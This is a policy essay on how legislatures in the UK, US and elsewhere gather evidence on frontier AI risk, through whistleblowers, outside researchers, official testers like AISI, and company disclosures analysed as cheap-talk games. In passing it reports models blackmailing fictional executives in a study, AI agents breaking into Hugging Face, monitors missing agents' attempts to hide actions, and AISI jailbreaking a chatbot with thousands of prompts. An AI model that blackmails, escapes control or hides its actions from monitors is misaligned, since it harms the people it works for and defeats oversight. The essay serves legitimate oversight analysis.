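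Legislators see much less than the authorities do. Cal OES does not have to show California's Legislature any individual report. From 2027 it must send an annual report that combines and anonymises the incidents, so members may learn how many occurred but not which company to question. New York's legislators will also depend largely on what the new office chooses to publish. Either state could let a small group of legislators read the full reports in confidence and question the developers about them in private. Those members would know which incidents to ask about at a public hearing, and could press developers to disclose the facts that pose no security risk.

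## The case for evidence from outside researchers and former employees

Supporters of evidence from outside researchers and former employees want legislatures to hear from people who are not selling a model. Outside researchers can publish their methods so that others can repeat the work, and former employees know about decisions that outsiders never see. Former employees could tell legislators, for example, that managers had blocked a worrying forecast or that staff had argued over whether to call a model dangerous. Legislators would not learn of either through a reporting duty, which covers only what the law counts as an incident.

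Few witnesses have both independence and inside knowledge. In January 2023 Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning, told a Commons committee that competition was pushing AI companies to drop safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs warned of AI arms race to the bottom*. He cited Google's public statement that it would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted because of pressure from OpenAI. Osborne spotted the pattern early, but he was relying on what Google had chosen to disclose. He had also co-founded an AI company, so an academic witness may have a commercial interest too.

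### The Senate hearing of 2024

On 17 September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned four people who had worked in or overseen AI companies: Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta (Hendrix, 2024). The chair, Richard Blumenthal, recalled that Sam Altman had once assured him in his office that red teams and other guardrails would prevent the technology's dangers.

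Saunders's testimony bore directly on that assurance. He said that for long periods, OpenAI's security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This is the most useful kind of insider evidence, because he was in a position to see the problem and OpenAI could have checked his claim against its own records. He also said that AI matching people at most valuable work might arrive in as little as three years. His job made that forecast better informed than most, but senators had no records to check it against.

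### New York and London in October 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. On 5 October he testified to the New York City Council at the Speaker's request. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, joined remotely.

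Eight days later Kokotajlo gave evidence to the BIST Committee in London, on a panel with Steven Adler, Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving. Adler is another former OpenAI researcher. Lynch was first author on a 2025 study, published with Anthropic, in which models blackmailed fictional executives in simulated companies. Irving had been chief scientist at AISI.

The clearest first-hand evidence in London concerned what OpenAI's staff could say. Koopman (2026) reports in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* that Kokotajlo told MPs he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public and that the company had kept some internal research and forecasts from being published. Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology "dangerous". MPs could follow up by asking which papers OpenAI had held back, who decided and why. The claims also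 matter for other evidence given to legislatures, because a committee that relies on a company's published research needs to know whether the company has been filtering it.

Other testimony was expert judgement, such as Coxon's statement to the council that nobody yet knows how to control any AI system. The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026) reports that he went further, saying developers could neither prevent models from forming their own goals nor stop them from acting on those goals. Other researchers can test these claims against published work without his inside knowledge. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI told the same hearing that companies should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). If Coxon is right, no such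 case exists for any current model. The council could have asked Dwyer for the written case for GPT-6 Astra.

The headlines came mostly from forecasts. Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on its current path, and said this "could" end in extinction. He gave the higher probability only to losing control, which is easy to miss in a short news report. Turner said, in the fuller quotation published by Ya Libnan, that there was a "reasonably high chance" that America was building its own adversary in the form of misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend. Dugan left out those words when quoting him in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, which made him sound certain.

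Kokotajlo's statement in London that the industry's risk tolerance was "catastrophically high" combines a factual claim with a moral one. Legislators can ask companies how much risk they accept, but they have to decide for themselves whether it is too much.

### What discourages insiders from speaking

According to Society for Computers & Law, the BIST Committee heard that contractual restrictions and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns. Non-disclosure agreements bar people from revealing confidential information, while non-disparagement agreements bar them from criticising the company, which can include criticism based on public facts.

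When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it and threatened to take back their vested equity, which they had already earned, if they refused. He refused, though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists published the terms that May, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity and released most former staff from the promise. But employees receive unvested equity only if they stay, so someone who resigns in protest or loses a job after speaking can still forfeit a large sum without breaking any agreement.

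Dismissal is the most direct deterrent. Days before the New York hearing, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The Journal reported that the information allegedly concerned rogue agents. OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. When council members asked about the case, Dwyer said she had not taken part in the decision and that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation.

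OpenAI did not publicly identify the information or its recipient, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers revealed a danger, put a secret at risk, or both. Either way, colleagues deciding whether to speak to a committee would notice the dismissals.

Critics who never worked for a developer can face legal demands. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit that had sponsored SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages with California legislators, former OpenAI employees and others. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI that received subpoenas that year. OpenAI's lawyers issued the subpoenas in its lawsuit against Elon Musk.

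OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. That was a legitimate question for a litigant, but it hardly explains why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages to legislators about a safety bill. Even if a court rejects such a demand, a small nonprofit has to pay a lawyer to resist it, and a former employee may hesitate to email the group.

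### What outside researchers cannot test

A university researcher usually accesses a commercial model through the same paid service as any customer. The researcher can send it prompts and record the answers, but cannot inspect its training data, switch off its filters or see the developer's logs. If the developer updates the model, repeating the experiment may give a different result. Researchers can examine open-weight models much more thoroughly, because anyone can download their trained parameters. But a finding about an open model may not apply to a closed one with different safeguards.

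Terms of service also restrict testing because they commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, which researchers must try to do to test those safeguards. Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that researchers therefore risk losing their accounts or facing legal action for work in the public interest. They proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Such a promise would not give researchers access to unreleased prototypes.

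Developers can also deny official testers access to their models. In September, LBC cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. A British government spokesperson replied that AISI still worked with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 16 November OpenAI offered much deeper access to four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can see some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. This access covers the internal work that legislators could not see in July.

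Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports, but the terms still leave OpenAI with considerable control. According to Apollo's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

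That last permission could be valuable to a committee, which could ask OpenAI about each refusal. Thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's September pledge to give them the same access as employees. University researchers without such an agreement do not get this access or these permissions.

### How far whistleblower law covers a legislator

The right recipient for a disclosure depends on the country and on what the employee wants to reveal. In the United States, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most federal civil servants, so it could cover a government tester but not an engineer at a developer. Sarbanes-Oxley is limited to fraud. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Testimony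 at a public hearing would not qualify because it is not confidential.

California's general whistleblower law is more useful to a witness. It bars employers from retaliating against an employee who testifies at a public body's hearing or inquiry, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the information reveals a breach of the law. This may not protect an employee who testifies about a dangerous model, because building one may not be illegal.

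SB 53 fills part of this gap. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has done nothing illegal. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the only recipients the act lists are the state attorney general, a federal authority, and people inside the company with the power to deal with the problem. A congressional committee might count as a federal authority, but the list does not include the California Legislature or outside safety organisations like the one in the OpenAI dismissals.

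An employee could still tell California legislators about a breach of SB 53 itself, such as a false public statement about catastrophic risk, because the general law would then protect the testimony. Someone with a warning about a lawful but dangerous practice would be safer going to the attorney general, whose office has shown interest in the subject. ITPro reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 and called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

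In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that it shows wrongdoing or a likely danger to someone's health or safety, and that disclosing it is in the public interest. A contract cannot override this protection. Workers can make such disclosures to members of the House of Commons, but only on subjects that the law already assigns to another listed body. Frontier AI has no regulator of its own, so an employee's warning would have to fall under a subject such as workplace safety or data protection. Otherwise, the disclosure must pass a stricter test, which considers whether it was reasonable to go outside the company.

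Parliamentary privilege protects formal evidence to a committee, so an employee should ask the clerk about submitting evidence before emailing an MP. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists insufficient whistleblower protection as one of ten gaps in Britain's safeguards.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill more of the gap in federal law. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it on 15 May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and contractors, a wider group than SB 53 covers. They could report security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, and a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to the public.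 Saunders told the Senate about such security weaknesses in 2024. As introduced, the bill names members and committees of Congress as recipients of these reports and stops employers from using contracts to waive its protections.

Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. The bill offers no financial reward, but one of the New York council's proposals would give whistleblowers part of any fine that resulted from their report. That could offset lost equity, although it would also give companies a reason to call the witness self-interested.

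### Doubts about insider evidence

Former employees' knowledge goes out of date. Adler left OpenAI in late 2024, and Kokotajlo left even earlier. Adler acknowledged to MPs that the company's culture might have changed since he left. Neither could say from experience how OpenAI handled the warnings of May and June 2026, but OpenAI's witness on the next panel had a chance to tell MPs what had changed.

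Self-selection is harder to correct. People who resign over safety are likely to be more worried than those who stay, and committees tend to invite the ones who speak publicly. There is some evidence that current staff are worried too. Evan Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he wrote in September that he saw a greater than 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, though he believed the company was trying its best. But one researcher's view does not show what most current staff think. To find out, a committee could commission an anonymous survey of safety staff at every large developer and ask about things they had seen, such as a test that continued after a warning.

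Former employees can also have interests of their own. UK Parliament listed three of the four London witnesses as leaders of organisations: Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, Adler at Guidelight AI Standards and Irving at Resolution. Their organisations may attract more support if lawmakers share their concerns, while some former staff still hold shares that give them a financial reason to play those concerns down. Other people suspect that the warnings help the companies. When the former minister Darren Jones called for a treaty in September, he noted that some people dismissed such talk as "marketing hype" before share sales. Coxon denied that it was a stunt. A claim about a specific date or decision can be true whatever the witness's motive, which is another reason to ask for such claims first.

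The most serious objection is that former employees have no duty to bring data, and usually no right to. Someone who copied logs before leaving might breach a contract or reveal a dangerous method. Supporters reply that a committee can learn from testimony which records to demand, which works well if the committee then demands them. LBC reported that in September Liam Byrne cited recent warnings from whistleblowers when he invited the four companies to London, so insiders have already helped to start an inquiry. MPs would still need OpenAI's records to learn which forecasts it held back.

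### A route for an academic group with one result

Suppose a university group finds that a common method of monitoring AI agents misses a third of their attempts to hide their actions. The result matters for incident reporting, because a developer cannot report what its monitor misses. The group should first tell the affected developers, and give them time to fix the weakness if publishing it could help an attacker. It should also check that its access agreement lets it publish. Then it can post a paper and its data online, leaving out any dangerous details.

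In Britain, the BIST Committee is the best first choice. According to UK Parliament, it plans targeted calls for evidence instead of one general call, so the group should ask the committee's staff which call will cover monitoring or incident reports. The committee opened a call on 18 November about a global convention on AI safety, and the group could respond if it can explain what the result means for checking whether countries or companies comply. The Commons science committee is a reasonable second contact, since its chair asked the government in September about AI systems that get around safety controls.

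In the US Congress, the group should start with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require developers of the largest models to report safety incidents and submit to outside verification (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, was rewriting it in November to expand incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, so committee chairs and many staff will change. It would be worth contacting Trahan's office in December, before the new text is final, and the committee's new staff in January.

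Lau and colleagues also describe a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members from both parties. It plans to help write bills and assess incidents. A caucus cannot issue subpoenas or create a hearing record, but its members may be willing to raise the result with the committee that has those powers.

Two pages are enough when a group first contacts a legislature. The opening paragraph should give the finding, the model versions, the test dates and the number of trials. The next should state the limits of the result, for example that nobody has tried the method on a developer's internal monitor. The group should then name the clause or recommendation that the result affects and suggest new wording. In Britain, the submission must be a new document that cites the paper, while a congressional office can take the paper as an attachment. In both cases, the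 group should state who funded the work.

After a week or two, the group can offer staff a short call and suggest one question for the companies, such as when they last tested their monitors against this method and how many attempts got through. If a company answers at a hearing, the group should check the transcript against its own data and send a correction if they conflict. It should also repeat the test when a new model comes out and tell the committee what it finds, especially if the weakness is gone.

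## The case for official scientific advisers

Suppose a developer tells the committee that the university group is wrong and that the developer's own monitor misses almost nothing. Few legislators could tell who is right. Supporters of official scientific advice want a public body to test such claims, or at least assess the research behind them, and report in plain language before anyone bases a law on the claims.

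As prime minister, Rishi Sunak set up what is now AISI in 2023. He gives his reason in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*: "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI.

### How the bodies compare

| Body | Whom it serves | What it can examine | What it publishes |
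|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (since 2023) | Ministers | Models and some company data, if developers agree | Selected test results, research and reports on trends |
| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, or POST (since 1989) | Both Houses of Parliament | Published research and interviews | Short briefings that outside experts review |
| Specialist advisers to UK committees | The committee that appoints them | Evidence the committee receives, including confidential evidence | Usually nothing under their own names |
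| US Office of Technology Assessment, or OTA (1972–1995) | Committees of Congress | Research and interviews; its board could issue subpoenas | Long reports with policy options |
| Technology assessment team at the US Government Accountability Office, or GAO (since 2019) | Congress | Federal agencies' records; companies mostly cooperate by choice | Reports with policy options |
| European Parliament's technology assessment panel, known as STOA (since 1987) | Members of the European Parliament | Published research, through researchers it hires | Studies and briefings |
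| International AI Safety Report (since 2024) | Governments and the public | Mainly published research | Periodic reviews without policy recommendations |

AISI is the only one of these that routinely tests frontier models itself. Its roughly 100 staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The Indian Express describes four of them trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Legislators learn more from knowing how long a model's refusals last under attack than from a system card's statement, even if true, that the model refuses such requests.

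AISI can also work quickly. It was the only government body outside the United States to get Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Anyone could read that outside assessment at least two weeks before members of the House Homeland Security Committee saw Anthropic's private demonstration. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks longer trends, comparing models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory procedures and measuring skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers.

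POST cannot run such tests. Its staff read the research, interview academics, companies and officials, and send a draft to outside reviewers. This suits an MP who needs to know what a safeguard test is before questioning a company about one. A specialist adviser is usually an academic, whom a committee pays by the day after they declare their interests. The adviser can read a company's confidential submission and tell members which question the company has avoided. California's governor used a temporary version of this approach when he convened an expert working group on frontier AI.

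OTA shows what a legislature can get from a larger staff of its own. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, supervised it, and committees requested its studies. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who concluded that a near-perfect missile defence in space was too remote a prospect to guide national policy. The Pentagon's missile defence office, which was working on President Reagan's plan for such a system, asked OTA to withdraw the paper. OTA had outside experts check it and kept it in print, which an office inside the Pentagon would have found much harder to do.

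Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, and GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, later took over part of OTA's work. In the European Parliament, members choose the subjects of STOA's studies, and STOA hires outside researchers to write them. GAO and STOA can both explain a technology well, but neither has a right to see a developer's test logs.

The International AI Safety Report began as an interim review in May 2024, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and coordinated by the AI Security Institute. The institute described it as covering areas of disagreement as well as findings, which helps legislators who would otherwise hear from one expert at a time. When the first full edition was published on 29 January 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) sent a copy to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee. But a review of published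 research can't include an incident that a developer has not disclosed. The second edition appeared in February 2026, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### What AISI's director told MPs in October

At the BIST Committee's hearing on 13 October 2026, Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told MPs that the institute does not certify models. Infobae reported that it also cannot stop a company from releasing a model that the institute considers dangerous.

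Legislators should not assume that a model passed when a developer or minister says AISI tested it. In September a government spokesperson cited AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra to show that the British system was working. The test may well have made the model safer, but the spokesperson did not say what AISI found or what OpenAI changed as a result.

AISI has good reasons not to certify models. If it approved a model that later caused harm, it would have a motive to defend its decision, and developers may show more to a tester than to a licensing authority. But without certification, MPs must decide for themselves how worried to be. AISI could still help them by publishing, for each model, how many serious weaknesses it reported to the developer and how many the developer fixed before release. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks models, told the New York Times that companies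 try to fix what his team finds and report back, so the institute should already have much of this information.

### The letter of November 2026

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs. He read out passages from a letter AISI had sent him over the weekend. 10 Downing Street said he had asked the institute to publish it that afternoon, and it went online the same day under the title *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

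The letter is about developers using AI systems to build the next ones. If that work needed no people, each system could build a more capable successor, a process called recursive self-improvement. Partial automation is also risky. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and the mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

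The directors hedged the main claims. In the passages quoted in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, they call it "highly uncertain" how far the trend will go, including whether AI could build better AI without people. They begin their conclusion with "We believe, though remain highly uncertain" and warn that AI "could" outpace people's ability to supervise and control it if development continues as it is. The passages Burnham read give no probability.

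The letter also gives reasons the forecast might be wrong, according to a summary by Inc. Russia. A shortage of computing power or new training data could slow progress, as could AI systems' inability to interpret ambiguous results without help. The directors admit they don't know when development will speed up or by how much, and that many of their figures come from the developers' own estimates.

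The letter is firmer on one important point. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes it as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Legislators should read this as a lack of evidence, not as a demonstration by AISI that the techniques will fail.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did most of the work on 26 per cent of its research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company had recorded no fully autonomous development of a new model. OpenAI reported that its average researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day's work at the start of the year. These figures show that both developers use AI heavily, but they don't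 measure how much sooner the next model will arrive, because extra work by agents may produce little of value.

AISI has measured a related trend itself. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, and by February was doubling in less than five. This is better evidence of speed because AISI ran the tests, but breaking into a computer is a different task from designing a new AI model.

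Burnham deserves credit for reading the caveats aloud, but his office's press release dropped the words "highly uncertain" and described him as warning of a "dangerous tipping point". The news agencies also disagreed about who had said that self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Reuters attributed this to the letter, while an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, attributed it to Burnham. The claim would be a scientific assessment if it came from the letter, but a politician's summary if it came from Burnham. The committee chairs questioned him about a letter they had probably not read. If AISI had sent it to them that morning, they could have asked which of its figures the institute had checked.

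### Answering to ministers

The letter went to the prime minister, who chose which parts to read and when the public would see the rest. It supported the international agreement on AI that he was proposing that day. Critics could reasonably ask whether he would have been as keen to publish a letter that undermined his policy.

The position of the AI Security Institute (AISI) in government makes this a lasting concern. AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, and its stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks. In August 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's AI adviser, reporting directly to him and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). Parliament has often heard about AISI through ministers. In a 2025 letter, Peter Kyle, then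 technology secretary, promised to "continue to update both Houses" on its work.

Committees can approach AISI directly, but they may have to wait. In a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked in July to meet the institute and that nobody had confirmed the request until that week.

South African officials have been even less available. On 17 November they told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the country's redrafted AI policy, according to iAfrica's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*. The committee still heard a detailed proposal for an AI law at that meeting, because its own researcher had written one.

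Ministers can also change what an official body studies. In February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The press release also announced a deal with Anthropic to help the economy grow, so the department was courting a company whose models its institute tested. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* cites a Politico report that the institute's website had stopped giving "public accountability" as a reason for testing models. Transformer welcomed the change as a clearer focus on catastrophic risks.

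The problem so far has been that legislators get AISI's evidence late and through someone else. None of this shows that a minister has altered a finding.

### Access, staff and survival

AISI depends on the companies it tests for access to their models. Anthropic reportedly withheld a model from it in September, and a tester that fears losing access might soften its reports. AISI's record is somewhat reassuring because it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested and says so publicly, but outsiders cannot tell what it has decided not to publish. The November letter also acknowledges that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so governments can be late to learn what those models can do.

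Staff also move between developers and government. Leung worked at OpenAI before she joined AISI. In the United States, Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and became head of safety at the government's main AI agency in 2024. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation while still advising the agency. According to UK Parliament, Onwurah told the British government in September that she was concerned about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, taking a global lobbying role.

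A government that refused to hire from developers would lose many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. These people's views also don't reliably follow their employers' interests. In lectures he gave in a personal capacity, Christiano (2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. The greater worry is probably that officials who hope for a job at a company will go easy on it while still in government. A ban on joining a developer for a year or two after testing its models would help, but it would make the government job harder to fill.

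Finally, governments can close or shrink these bodies. AISI has no statute of its own, so a minister could rename and refocus it in one speech. Its American counterpart has changed its name twice and gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

### What a law could change

Supporters reply that legislation could fix most of these weaknesses, starting with access. In February 2025 Kyle told The Times that Britain's voluntary testing agreements would become mandatory. The campaign group ControlAI says the government also promised to make AISI a statutory body. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that ministers had introduced no such bill by December that year. They still have not introduced one.

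Kyle's plan would have required companies to submit models for testing before release. This left a serious gap, because it would have missed internal prototypes like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. A right of access would need to cover powerful models, and the logs of what they do, from the time a company starts using them internally.

LabourList and ControlAI both want AISI to become a regulator, and ControlAI wants it to license developers. AISI could then stop a release, but it would have its own approvals to defend when it reported test results to Parliament. It would be better to give the licensing power to a separate regulator and let AISI report on whether that regulator's decisions match the test results.

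A duty to report to the legislature could follow the model of Britain's National Audit Office, which examines government spending. Its head is an officer of the House of Commons and has a legal right to government documents, and a group of MPs reviews its budget. On this model, AISI would send its findings to a committee and to ministers at the same time, so a minister could disagree with a finding but not delay it. Dangerous details would go in a confidential annex.

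Even this would not guarantee AISI's survival. OTA had a statute and a board with equal numbers from both parties, reported directly to Congress, and cost a little over $20 million a year. Congress closed it by cutting off its funding, without repealing the act that created it. So legislators who want independent advice also have to keep paying for it when the findings are unwelcome.

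## How commercial incentives shape what developers say

Much of the safety evidence that legislatures receive starts with a company that earns money from the model in question, even when another body submits it. Many of the figures in AISI's letter of November 2026, for example, came from the developers' own estimates. A company can distort the evidence without lying by choosing which results to mention and how to describe them.

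### What a developer stands to gain or lose

Revenue and release dates are the most direct stakes. Suppose a new model would bring in $50 million a week, and legislators are deciding whether an outside body must first test it for eight weeks. The test would delay $400 million in sales, and some customers might go to a competitor in the meantime. By comparison, the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The company's managers may sincerely believe that a two-week test is enough, but it would also delay $300 million less in sales, which gives them a reason not to look too hard for evidence against it.

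A company that plans to sell shares wants investors to think its models are both powerful and under control. Warning legislators about what AI will soon be able to do can make the models seem powerful, but admitting that agents escaped from a test makes investors doubt that they are under control. Securities law gives the company a reason to disclose such problems, because it can be liable to investors if it hides a material risk when it offers shares. A danger that a witness played down in a hearing may therefore appear in the company's prospectus a few months later.

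Lawsuits give companies a reason to say less. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, so anything the company now tells a committee about the Hugging Face break-in could help the state's lawyers.

Legislation also changes what rivals have to spend. A rule that costs every developer $10 million a year takes 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 10 per cent for one that earns $100 million. The larger company might welcome the rule and exaggerate a danger to get it. Legislators therefore can't assume that commercial bias always makes AI sound safer than it is.

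### Claims that nobody can check

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that nobody can verify and that bring the speaker no direct penalty or reward. They have studied what an expert with a known bias can credibly tell a decision-maker through such claims. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model, and an MIT OpenCourseWare economics lecture works through a simple version.

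In the simple version applied to AI, the right amount of freedom for a model is a number *t* between 0 (a near-ban) and 1 (no restrictions). The developer knows *t* from its tests, but the legislature considers every value equally likely. The legislature chooses a law *y* and wants it as close to *t* as possible, so its loss is (*y* − *t*)². The developer wants slightly more freedom, *t* + *b*, so its loss is (*y* − *t* − *b*)². Both sides know *b*, the developer's bias.

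The developer cannot credibly report the exact value of *t*. If the legislature believed every number, a developer that found *t* = 0.5 would report 0.5 + *b* and get the law it wanted. The legislature would anticipate this and stop believing the numbers.

A vaguer message can still work. Suppose the developer reports only "dangerous" if *t* is below some cut-off *c*, and "fairly safe" if it is above. The legislature responds to each message with the midpoint of the matching range, which is *c*/2 for "dangerous" and (1 + *c*)/2 for "fairly safe". The developer will report honestly only if it doesn't mind which message it sends when *t* is exactly *c*. Its ideal law at that point, *c* + *b*, must then lie halfway between the two laws on offer:

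*c* + *b* = *c*/2 + 1/4, so *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*

The cut-off has to be above zero, which requires a bias below 1/4. By the same reasoning, when there are more messages, each range is 4*b* wider than the one below it. If there are *N* ranges and the narrowest has width *d*, their widths add up to *Nd* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *d* must be positive, *N* messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

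| Bias *b* | Most messages possible | Ranges of *t* | Laws the legislature chooses | Reduction in the legislature's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0–0.1, 0.1–1 | 0.05, 0.55 | 27% |
| 0.25 | 1, which conveys nothing | 0–1 | 0.5 | 0% |

The last column compares the result with the result for a legislature that hears nothing. A developer with a small bias still conveys most of the useful information, but one with a bias of 0.2 admits to danger only in the worst tenth of cases and describes the rest as fairly safe.

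The ranges get wider towards the safe end, so the legislature learns more from a warning than from a reassurance. This holds only if the developer wants looser rules. If a company would gain from strict rules on its rivals, the pattern reverses and its warnings are vaguer than its reassurances.

The developer also loses from its own bias. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the expert knows the facts, both sides would prefer the equilibrium in which the expert sends the most distinct messages. A legislature in their model is not misled on average, because it knows the bias and allows for it. Real legislators rarely know the size or direction of the bias, so they can be misled as well as underinformed.

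General assurances and forecasts fit this model best. When companies refused to give the New York council a probability of catastrophe, Google's witness blamed the immaturity of the science. If the model is right, council members would also have had little reason to believe a precise figure from a company with so much at stake. Legislators could reduce the bias by making developers pay for harm their AI systems cause, since a lax law would then cost developers too. But liability would also make developers more reluctant to admit to a failure afterwards.

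### Results that a developer can keep to itself

Unlike an assurance, a test log is something others can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates cheap talk from models in which people "can withhold information but not lie". Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed those models in 1981. Their optimistic conclusion was that people will disclose even unfavourable information, because their audience assumes the worst about anything they withhold.

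CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains the "unraveling" argument, in which nobody has to compel companies to disclose their results because silence counts as bad news. Suppose a developer has tested its safeguards, and legislators think it equally likely that the safeguards stopped 90, 70, 50, 30 or 10 per cent of attacks. If every developer kept quiet, legislators would assume the average, 50, so a developer with 90 or 70 would publish. Silence would then mean 50 or less, with an average of 30, so a developer with 50 would publish too. A developer with 30 would then do the same, and legislators would conclude that a silent company had scored 10.

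The argument depends on the audience knowing that the result exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts that would move the share price without changing the company's earnings. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains part of the answer, which is that sellers with bad news can pass for sellers with no news.

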